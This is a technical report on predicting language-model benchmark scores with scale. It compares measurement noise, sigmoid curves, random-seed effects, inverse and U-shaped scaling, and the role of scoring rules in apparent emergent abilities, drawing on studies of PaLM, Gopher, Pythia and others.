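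A wide range of sizes therefore matters more than a large number of models. PaLM's three sizes cover less than two orders of magnitude in parameters. But the calculation assumes that all the models fall on the same line, and mixing 11 architectures adds differences unrelated to scale. A wide range also doesn't help if most of the models in it score at chance.

### Filling gaps in a record

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, reported a much higher figure, an R² above 95% on a random selection of held-out results. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, and trained small neural networks to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

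This result is compatible with Vance's R² of 0.04 because it measures how well scores can be predicted, while hers measures how well gains can be predicted. Scores vary enormously between tasks because some tasks are much easier than others, so a simple formula that added one number for the model and another for the task already reached an R² of 0.71. That formula gives every task the same gain from one model to the next, so it can't predict which tasks will gain most.

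The network's accuracy also depended heavily on which results were missing.

| What the network had to predict | R² |
|---|---|
| Results hidden at random | 0.95 |
| All results for certain pairs of model and task | 0.93 |
| Certain families on certain tasks, with no results for any such pair | 0.86 |
| Scores with three solved examples, from scores with up to two | 0.93 |
| Scores of the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 |
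| Scores of the largest PaLM model | 0.15 |

Filling a gap between known results is easy. A model that scores 40% with one solved example and 44% with three will probably score about 42% with two. Even in the 0.86 test, the network's training data included the hidden families' results on other tasks and other families' results on the hidden tasks. The comparison of GPT-3 and Gopher showed that another family's results can be very informative.

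Extrapolating to the largest model in a family means predicting its scores without results from a larger model in that family. For the largest GPT-3 model, the network could still learn from larger models in other families. But no other model in the collection was as large as PaLM's 540B version, and PaLM had only two smaller sizes. The typical error for that model was 27 points, and the R² was 0.15, only slightly better than guessing the same score for every task.

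Some of this failure came from the network. When Ye and colleagues chose between versions of the network using a tenth of the large PaLM model's results, which they did not train on, the R² rose to 0.57. The network also made no assumption about the shape of the curves, so its failure isn't evidence against sigmoid curves in particular.

Sudden improvement didn't always make a task hard to predict. One of the most predictable tasks was a set of modified arithmetic problems on which models improve abruptly. The team suggested that the network had learned about the jump from the results of other models, or from prompts with a different number of examples. The network's errors were often overestimates, and in several cases it predicted a jump that didn't happen.

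### Measuring gradual and sudden improvement

BIG-bench's creators proposed two measures of how a task improves, called linearity and breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Put the models in order of size and call the change in score between neighbouring models a step. Then:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

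The quantity I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest did. A single large step greatly increases the mean of the squared steps but barely affects their median, so a task that improves in one jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Three invented tasks, each with scores from five models, illustrate this.

| Scores, smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
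|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20, 21, 20, 21, 60 | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| 30, 45, 25, 50, 40 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Breakthroughness is very sensitive to noise near the floor. If the second task's scores were 20, 22, 20, 22 and 60, its breakthroughness would be 20 instead of 40, although a one-point difference at the floor is probably luck. A test with more questions has less noise at the floor, so it tends to have higher breakthroughness even if the underlying curve is the same.

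*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-bench's 450 co-authors, reports that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory. Breakthroughs were more common on tasks with several steps and on tasks with a brittle scoring rule, such as one that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 12 high-linearity tasks with 6 high-breakthroughness tasks at different points in training. It plots accuracy against perplexity, a measure of prediction error that falls as models improve. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. At about the same point, the 30B and 175B models began to separate the right options from the wrong ones more clearly. On the high-linearity tasks, accuracy rose gradually. Both patterns are consistent with sigmoid curves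 that have different growth rates, but the researchers chose the tasks because they looked gradual or sudden.

### PaLM's jumps

Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* compared the 540B model's BIG-bench scores with the trend from the two smaller models. The largest model scored well above that trend on about a quarter of the tasks, but average performance on 58 of the tasks followed a roughly straight line against the logarithm of scale.

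Both noise and sigmoid curves can produce such jumps. Even without noise, scores that follow a sigmoid curve depart from a straight line. For Task B, one of the three invented PaLM tasks near the beginning of this report, a straight line through the two smaller models' scores reaches about 43% at 540B, but the noiseless curve reaches 88.7%. For Task A, the straight line reaches an impossible 147%, while the curve levels off just below 100%.

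The distance from the line includes the errors in all three scores and counts the middle error twice, so with equal steps its variance is six times that of a single score. On a 100-question test where each score has a standard error of 4.4 points, the distance has a standard deviation of 10.8 points. Noise alone would put about 18% of such tasks more than 10 points above the line. With 1,000 questions, it would put only about 0.2% there. Noise would also put as many tasks below the line as above it, so a large excess of jumps over drops would be evidence against noise as the main cause.

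Some tasks show no early trend. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) assembled 21 BIG-bench tasks, including some on which PaLM's scores were nearly flat between 8B and 62B parameters but improved suddenly at 540B. Any curve fitted to the two smaller models would be nearly flat, whether or not the scores contained noise.

### Tasks without a reliable trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

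Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so the 39% isn't a success rate for sigmoid curves. They classified sudden S-shaped rises as irregular because such rises are hard to extrapolate, yet a defender of sigmoid curves would expect them. The heavily fluctuating tasks fit the noise explanation better, and steady declines fit neither well.

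They also sorted tasks by the shape of their trends, which is different from predicting held-out models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this sorting as showing that only a minority of the trends extrapolate reliably. That is plausible, but it goes slightly beyond what the sorting shows.

Scores on the same task could also follow different trends in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in the other. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the other study, which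 covered a wider range.

A midpoint on this scale can depend even on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, which asks questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset improved sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code, the C4 models improved sooner.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows a simple function of training computation when researchers control the experimental conditions. This suggests that some of the irregularity in task trends comes from differences between experiments rather than from the tasks themselves.

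### Scores that fall before they rise

There was never a strong theoretical reason to expect sigmoid curves. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a forecaster who had used them for benchmark scores admitted that the choice "was never that well-motivated". Some scores fall as models grow, even on tests with many questions, and a rising logistic curve can't fit that decline.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model must write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models are more likely to continue with the familiar ending. For most of the winning tasks, performance declined with size in most of the model series tested, so the decline was not just chance variation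 in one training run.

These declines don't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM on all 11 tasks. With the 540B model included, performance still got worse with scale on four, fell and then rose on six, and improved on one. The proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and doing well on the distractor leads to wrong answers on the real one. Medium-sized models learn the distractor, and only larger models learn to ignore it. But on some of the tasks that recovered, the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

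The contest looked for unusual tasks, but a similar pattern may be present within ordinary exams. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU. They divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. With scale, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups began to improve.

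One of the hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, which is below chance, and gave 29% to an option that would have been correct without the "doesn't".

Part of this pattern may arise because Wu and Lo defined hard questions as those on which the smaller models did badly. If models become more confident as they grow but not yet more knowledgeable, their scores will fall on questions where the answer they rate most likely is wrong and rise where it happens to be right. Sorting by the smaller models' mistakes would then separate these two kinds of question even if neither was inherently harder.

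Wu and Lo also used the two patterns to make a forecast. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the point where MMLU scores start to rise sharply, then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. The combined curve predicted the rise, while an ordinary sigmoid curve fitted to the same models missed it. But the test was not completely blind, because they chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the full pattern and judged by eye where the rise began.

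Non-sigmoid curves weaken the simple version of the noiseless explanation in which each task has one midpoint and one growth rate. They don't rule out noiseless curves in general. Adding a falling logistic curve for the distractor to a rising one for the real task gives a U-shape:

score = floor − a / (1 + e^(−k₁(x − m₁))) + b / (1 + e^(−k₂(x − m₂)))

Here a is the loss from learning the distractor and b is the gain from learning the real task. The formula has seven adjustable parameters, but Gopher came in only six sizes, so the formula could fit almost any set of scores without making a useful prediction.

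Falling scores also make it harder to recognise noise. A drop from the small to the medium model followed by a rise looks like regression to the mean, but a distractor task produces the same pattern without noise. The four noiseless tasks with a growth rate of 3 in the earlier example had a gain correlation of −0.11. Adding one U-shaped task that scores 25%, 15% and 60% lowers it to −0.28. Retraining the medium model would help tell the two causes apart, because a distractor should lower the score again.

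### Back-tests from 2026

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, compared logistic curves with a neural network that assumes no curve shape. They fitted both to training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted scores on 66 tasks for runs left out of the fitting. The logistic curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average and the network by 1.99. The table shows the average errors on four benchmarks. One version of the network used only a run's earlier scores, and the full version also used the model's success at predicting individual words.

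| Benchmark | Guessing the task's average | Logistic curve | Network, earlier scores only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

All the errors are small partly because the scores vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score was off by only 3.9 points, and the logistic curve barely improved on that.

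A network given only earlier scores beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. A task's history can therefore help a great deal when the task has been measured many times. However, the network saw the first fifth of each new run before predicting the rest, while the logistic curve used the same parameters for every run. Some of the network's advantage probably came from seeing whether a run started high or low. Most of these forecasts also follow one model through its training, which is easier than predicting the score of a much larger model.

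Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying each model's true future loss. Even so, the curves' error was about four times as large on model families trained elsewhere as on new runs of familiar models. A task's sigmoid parameters evidently don't transfer well from one training recipe to another.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, predicting scores on GM8K, a set of school maths problems, for Delphi, a series of models trained with 12 different amounts of computation. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. An ordinary sigmoid curve, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation as the largest model, predicted a score 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to a tenth as much reduced the error only to 12 points, because nearly all of them still scored close to zero.

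The team then made the problems easier by degrees. In two versions of the method, the model sees part of a worked solution. In the third, a stronger model influences its choice of words. With half the words of the solution visible, all but the very smallest Delphi models scored above 7%. The team fitted one formula to the scores at every level of help:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

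C is the model's scale, H is the amount of help, and F, L and A set the floor and ceiling. The three β's are fitted numbers. Because C and H appear in the same sum, more help shifts the curve towards smaller models without changing its growth rate. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original problems. This forecast was within 3 points of the largest model's score when the help came from the stronger model and the curve was fitted only to models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation.

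Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary sigmoid curves. The 21 is not a typical error for such curves, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out every case in which all the models scored above zero, which left only the cases where an ordinary fit has the least information.

Their result supports the idea that a smooth curve can exist while a task's scores are still at the floor. But the single formula is only an approximation. Fitting all the models and levels of help together gave an average error of a little over 3 points on the two versions with worked solutions, about twice the error from fitting a separate curve for each model or level of help.

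## When the random seed decides whether a skill appears

Anyone who fits a curve to one model per size assumes that training the same model again would give nearly the same score. This is usually true for benchmark averages, which tend to move by a point or less with a new seed. On some tasks, however, models that differ only in their seed mostly either learn the skill or fail to, with few in between. Noise and sigmoid curves can then both be part of the explanation, because each training run has a steep curve and the point where it rises varies randomly between runs.

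### Hundreds of copies of the same small model

The best evidence comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised in February 2026) by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two artificial tasks. In the counting task, the model sees two numbers and must write every number from one to the other. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with hints that help it line up the digits.

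The training examples had counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits. The tests used counting sequences of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits, so a model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths in its training data. At each model size, the team trained 250 copies for counting and 200 for addition, each with its own random seed.

At many sizes, the addition scores fell into a low cluster and a high cluster, so someone who trained a single model could have got either result. For counting, the team looked for the seeds with the most sudden and most gradual improvement across sizes. With the same training data and settings, one gave a sudden jump and the other a nearly straight line. These two are the extremes of 250, so they don't show how common each pattern is. Using the same seed at every size also doesn't link the models, because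 it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a sudden jump in single runs can come from a gradual change in the probability of success.

There was still a real threshold, but it came at a smaller model size than the jump. One-layer models trained to count were almost perfect at the lengths in their training data but never managed longer sequences, however wide the models were. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a forecaster with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

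Changes in the probability of success can also produce a U-shaped curve. When the team made the counting models wider without adding layers, the average score fell before it rose. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but the share of runs that succeeded initially fell.

### Do the clusters come from the scoring?

Both tasks give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, which could split similar models into passes and failures. The team therefore also measured each model's loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The addition runs still formed two clusters, but the counting runs were less clear-cut. Even where the counting clusters were most distinct, only about a quarter of runs failed, and the failures formed a broad bump on a long tail.

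The team then tried real language models. Training hundreds of them from scratch would have cost too much, so the team took two already trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and replaced the weights in their last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. It then continued training each whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The paper reports 80 reinitialisations for each mixture, although its appendix gives 20 for the plots of the larger model.

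| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5B | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5B | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5B | 10% | All around 25% or above |

More practice questions and a larger model had the same effect, which was to make success more likely until every run succeeded.

A score near 0% on a four-option test is far worse than guessing. The models in the low cluster had failed to relearn how to give a valid answer, so the two clusters mainly reflect whether a model knew the answer format. Gopher's exam scores couldn't have split this way, because Rae and colleagues counted whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the answer. The experiment is good evidence that chance can decide whether a model picks up an answer format, but much weaker evidence that chance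 decides whether a model knows chemistry.

The clusters remained when the team measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy. For the 0.5B model with 10% MMLU questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer watching only that loss would not have seen that some runs lacked the skill.

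### When the skill appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to find out what the lucky runs had learned. They studied Pythia, a series of open models with many saved checkpoints, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

In one test, the model sees a sequence, then the same sequence again without its last item, and has to supply that item. A run counted as having learned the skill if the model gave the right token the highest probability at the end of training. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some runs never learned it.

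The runs that learned the skill did so at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run the team plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure too, so a pass mark can't have created the jump.

The jump came when certain attention heads changed. An attention head is a part of the network that controls how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

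To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the team recorded them in the checkpoint just after it and forced them onto the same heads in the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed except for these patterns. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing alone. However, the measured effect is somewhat inflated because the team chose the heads that had helped most when patched one at a time.

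Each test used a single prompt. When the team tried several prompts for the same copying task, the jump came at different times in the same training run. A benchmark averages over many questions, so its score should rise less abruptly than the probability of any one answer. The prompts did rely on some of the same attention heads. In the 410M models, the sets of important heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

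### The mixture model

Write q(s) for the probability that a run at scale s succeeds, F for the score of a failed run and G for the score of a successful one. Ordinary error adds a variance of σ² to both. Across many runs at the same scale:

average score = F + q(s)(G − F)

variance = q(s)(1 − q(s))(G − F)² + σ²

In the simplest case, each run has a very steep curve with its own midpoint, and it succeeds if that midpoint is below s. Then q(s) is the share of midpoints below s. If the midpoints follow a logistic distribution centred on m, then:

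q(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

This is the logistic function again, but here it gives the probability of success, not the score.

Suppose failed runs score 25%, successful runs score 75%, and there is no other error. Five models are equally spaced in scale, the middle one is at m, and k is 1.5 per step.

| Model size | Probability of success | Average over many runs | Standard deviation between runs |
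|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 27.4% | 10.6 points |
| 2 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 19.3 points |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| 4 | 81.8% | 65.9% | 19.3 points |
| 5 | 95.3% | 72.6% | 10.6 points |

The average never rises by more than 16 points from one size to the next, but a developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 25% and 75%. The series has a 74% chance of containing a single jump of 50 points and no drops. In that case, the jump has a 41% chance of coming just before the middle size and the same chance of coming just after it. The series also has a 25% chance of containing at least one drop of 50 points, because chance affects each model separately and a larger model can miss a skill that a smaller one learned.

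If runs instead varied symmetrically around the same averages, with a standard deviation of 2 points, nearly every run at the middle size would score between 46% and 54%, and a single run would estimate the average well. In the mixture, no run at that size scores near 50%. Measuring the average with a standard error of 2.5 points would take 100 runs, and adding questions to the test wouldn't help.

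A handful of runs can also miss the second cluster. At the smallest size, there is a 62% chance that ten runs will all fail. A researcher who saw those ten identical scores could easily conclude that the seed doesn't matter.

### What the mixture predicts for successive gains

A lucky medium model raises the gain before it and lowers the gain after it, just as a lucky score on the test does. Luck with the seed should therefore push the gain correlation down. Suppose that the tasks' average midpoints are spread over a very wide range, all successes are worth the same number of points, and luck on one task is independent of luck on another. Let D be k multiplied by the distance between neighbouring models, and let A(D) = D/(e^D − 1). Then:

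gain correlation = −(2A(D) − A(2D)) / (2A(D) + D)

With D = 1.5, as in the table, the correlation is −0.30. With D = 4 it is only −0.04, because few tasks are at a stage where the seed matters for two neighbouring models. As D approaches zero, almost every change is due to luck and the correlation approaches −0.5.

Vance's near-zero correlations for the larger models therefore fit best if the seed matters only over a range of sizes that is narrow compared with the steps between those models. With D = 1.5, training the medium model twice and using a different copy to calculate each gain would change the correlation from −0.30 to +0.13.

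The agreement between GPT-3 and Gopher is evidence that the seed isn't the main reason Gopher gained more on some exam subjects than on others. But luck in learning the answer format would raise or lower scores on all subjects together, so comparing the order of the subjects wouldn't reveal it.

### Why larger models succeed more often

A larger network may simply make more attempts at finding the right pattern. Edelman, Goel and colleagues studied this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) with a puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light, and flipping any one of those few turns it on or off. The network has to learn which switches matter. A single switch gives no clue on its own, so progress depends heavily on the network's starting weights.

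They trained small two-layer networks 50 times for each combination of width and amount of data, and wider networks succeeded more often. They attribute this to each neuron starting from different random weights, which makes a wide network more likely to contain a neuron that happens to start close to the answer.

A simplified calculation shows why the probability would rise smoothly. If a network makes n independent attempts, each with a small chance c of working, then:

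q = 1 − (1 − c)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Raising that probability from 5% to 95% takes about 58 times as many attempts, for any small chance per attempt. Real neurons and heads aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Baherwani and colleagues found something similar for attention. On two artificial tasks, models with more heads generally learned better, and nudging the heads towards the right pattern removed the long wait before learning began. But adding layers made models worse at one of the tasks, so more parameters don't always make a model more likely to learn a skill.

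### How far this applies to larger models

These experiments were run under conditions where chance is likely to matter. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny and were tested on examples longer than those in the training data, where results are known to vary between seeds. The Qwen models kept nearly all of their original weights, so they resemble a damaged model relearning a skill more than a new model learning it. That could exaggerate the effect of chance, because the damage creates an obstacle that normal training doesn't have, or understate it, because all the runs started with the same knowledge. The Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary.

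Scores on whole benchmarks vary much less between seeds, even for the same kind of Pythia model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new runs at each of the five sizes, changing both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss.

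However, runs with similar average scores can still give different answers. Agreement between the answers of two Pythia runs on two science benchmarks was typically about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The seed may therefore change the answers to many individual questions without changing the total score much.

Chance also has a limited effect on the order in which models learn skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or translating a word and then reversing it, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which models first passed a fixed accuracy on each task was similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even though the models came from different developers and were trained on different text.

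This is compatible with random timing. Copying is so much easier than multi-step arithmetic that only a very large random delay would make it appear second. But two tasks of similar difficulty could easily change order between training runs. Each task plausibly has a typical midpoint that shifts somewhat from run to run.

Very little is known about seed effects in large models. Among the ten 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the variation between seeds stayed fairly constant on three benchmarks as scores improved. That is evidence against the scores forming two large clusters on those benchmarks, since clusters would make the variation grow and then shrink. But training stopped at 210 billion tokens, long before the team's single 13B model jumped on MMLU with lettered answers, so these runs can't show whether ten models with different seeds would have jumped together.

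Cost is the main reason for the lack of evidence. *Pythia* (2023) reports that its developers considered training their models with 25 seeds but gave up the idea because it would have cost about $10 million. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and notes that even this is uncommon. Two studies it cites compared training methods on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with a single run per method. Frontier models are far more expensive to train, and there appears to be no public set of repeated training runs at that scale.

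Luck may matter less in frontier models because they have more attention heads and see far more examples of most skills, both of which made success more reliable in the small experiments. It may matter more for skills that are rare in the training text. According to *Physics of Language Models*, models that have seen one-step and three-step reasoning problems but no two-step ones may learn the three-step kind only after very long training and at unpredictable times.

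But size doesn't always remove the randomness. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead will start with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules, and the test included only sentences where the two rules give different answers. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still decided which rule they learned.

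## Forecasting a single task under each explanation

If measurement noise hides a steady trend, better measurement will reveal it, and the formula for equal steps can be used to calculate how much the gain correlation would rise. Suppose the true gains vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the models score a little above chance on four-option exams. With 100 questions per exam, each score has a standard error of 4.4 points and the gain correlation is 0.22. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Vance found for PaLM. The correlation rises to 0.68 with 400 questions and to 0.90 with 1,600, which corresponds to an R² of 0.82.

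But more questions can't remove luck in training. If that luck adds an error of 2 points to each score, the correlation can't exceed 0.73, no matter how long the exams are. Training four copies of every model and averaging their scores would raise the limit to 0.92, but few developers would pay for that. Better measurement also helps only if the early gains contain a trend. Gopher's smaller versions were close to guessing on most exams, and longer exams would mainly have measured that poor performance more precisely.

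If random gains persist from one step to the next, a forecaster can predict only a range for a task. Suppose the task's true ability rises by 8 points per step on average, and the random part of each gain has a standard deviation of 10. The next gain will be between −12 and 28 points 95% of the time. Over four steps, the expected gain is 32 points, with a 95% range of −7 to 71. Adding test questions won't narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about what future models will learn.

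If tasks follow sigmoid curves, the forecaster needs to find the midpoint. A task far below its midpoint will hardly improve at the next step, while one just below it may improve a lot. But the scores of small models contain very little information about where the midpoint is.

### Three curves that start the same way

The three invented tasks in this table all have a floor of 25%. Each unit of scale is one step between models, such as a tenfold increase in size.

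| Curve | Midpoint | Growth rate | Ceiling | Score at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and steep | 4 | 2 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.2% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 62.5% | 91.1% |
| Late and shallow | 6 | 1 | 100% | 25.2% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 45.2% |
| Low ceiling | 3.54 | 2 | 55% | 25.0% | 25.2% | 26.3% | 32.6% | 46.4% | 53.5% |

At the first three scales, the first two curves differ by at most about 0.3 points, and the standard error on a 100-question exam is more than ten times that. Even a forecaster who knew that one of these two curves was right would need about 60,000 questions to separate them by two standard errors using all three scores. The fourth model helps only a little, because the gap there is 5.4 points and the standard error is 4.6, but the gap grows to 46 points two steps later.

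Most of the difficulty in telling the two curves apart comes from guessing. If they had a floor of 0%, as on an open-ended test, about 500 questions would be enough. The two smallest models would then together answer one or two questions correctly on the steep curve and four or five on the shallow one. On a test with four options per question, the number of lucky guesses varies too much for such a small difference to show.

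The low ceiling is even harder to detect. Its curve is within 0.05 points of the first at the first three scales and only 1.3 points lower at the fourth, where telling them apart would take almost 5,000 questions. Yet the first task later reaches 91%, while the low-ceiling task levels off in the 50s.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the general problem. Early data show how fast a process is growing but contain little information about what will eventually slow it. In one of the paper's examples, growth is purely exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements before that point wouldn't reveal the ceiling. If the forecaster assumes a logistic curve with a known floor, three exact values determine the rest of the curve, but only because the assumption supplies the information missing from the data. If those values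 are slightly noisy, a huge range of midpoints and ceilings fits about equally well.

Fitted curves also tend to place the midpoint too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example from early 2026, when a Wharton team fitted curves to measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The team forecast that progress would soon slow, but the next model released exceeded the forecast.

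Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than epidemics or oil production in one way, because they cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster can also estimate the curve's midpoint from other tasks or other model families, as GPT-3's scores could have been used for Gopher. The remaining option is to find a measurement that changes while the task's score is still at the floor.

### Partial credit and many attempts

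A model can improve a lot on a task before it ever gives a right answer. If the probability it gives to the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its accuracy on an ordinary test will probably be 0% both times. The logarithm of that probability, or log-probability, shows the improvement clearly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built an explanation of sudden progress on this observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. "Emergent" is the usual word for abilities that seem to be absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives no credit unless all of them are right. Treating the tokens as independent:

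accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

The loss here is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Steady progress on single tokens can look like a jump on whole answers. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gets a five-token answer right only 17% of the time, but at 90% per token it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many edits it would take to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring, so its apparent score of zero had come partly from having too few questions.

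They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

Under the formula, doubling the length of the answer has the same effect on accuracy as doubling the loss, so a longer answer shifts the curve toward larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, an answer four times as long needs a model 100 times as large for the same accuracy. Tasks could therefore have widely scattered midpoints even if they all depend on one smoothly improving skill.

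But the formula doesn't make the curves steep. At the same rate of improvement, size must increase nearly 30,000-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. The noiseless explanation of Vance's result works best with steep curves, and all-or-nothing scoring can produce them only if the loss on the task falls much faster than this.

A forecaster can learn more by giving partial credit, or by letting the model try each question many times. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting anything right on a 100-question test. With 100 attempts per question, it would be expected to succeed about ten times. Repeated attempts work for tasks like programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The forecaster also has to check which questions the successes come from, because ten successes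 on the same easy question are little evidence of how the model will do on the other 99.

### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported two objections to the paper in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Both objections seem fair to me. Someone who needs to know when a model will add correctly still needs a forecast of accuracy, and a smooth measure helps only if they know how to convert it into one.

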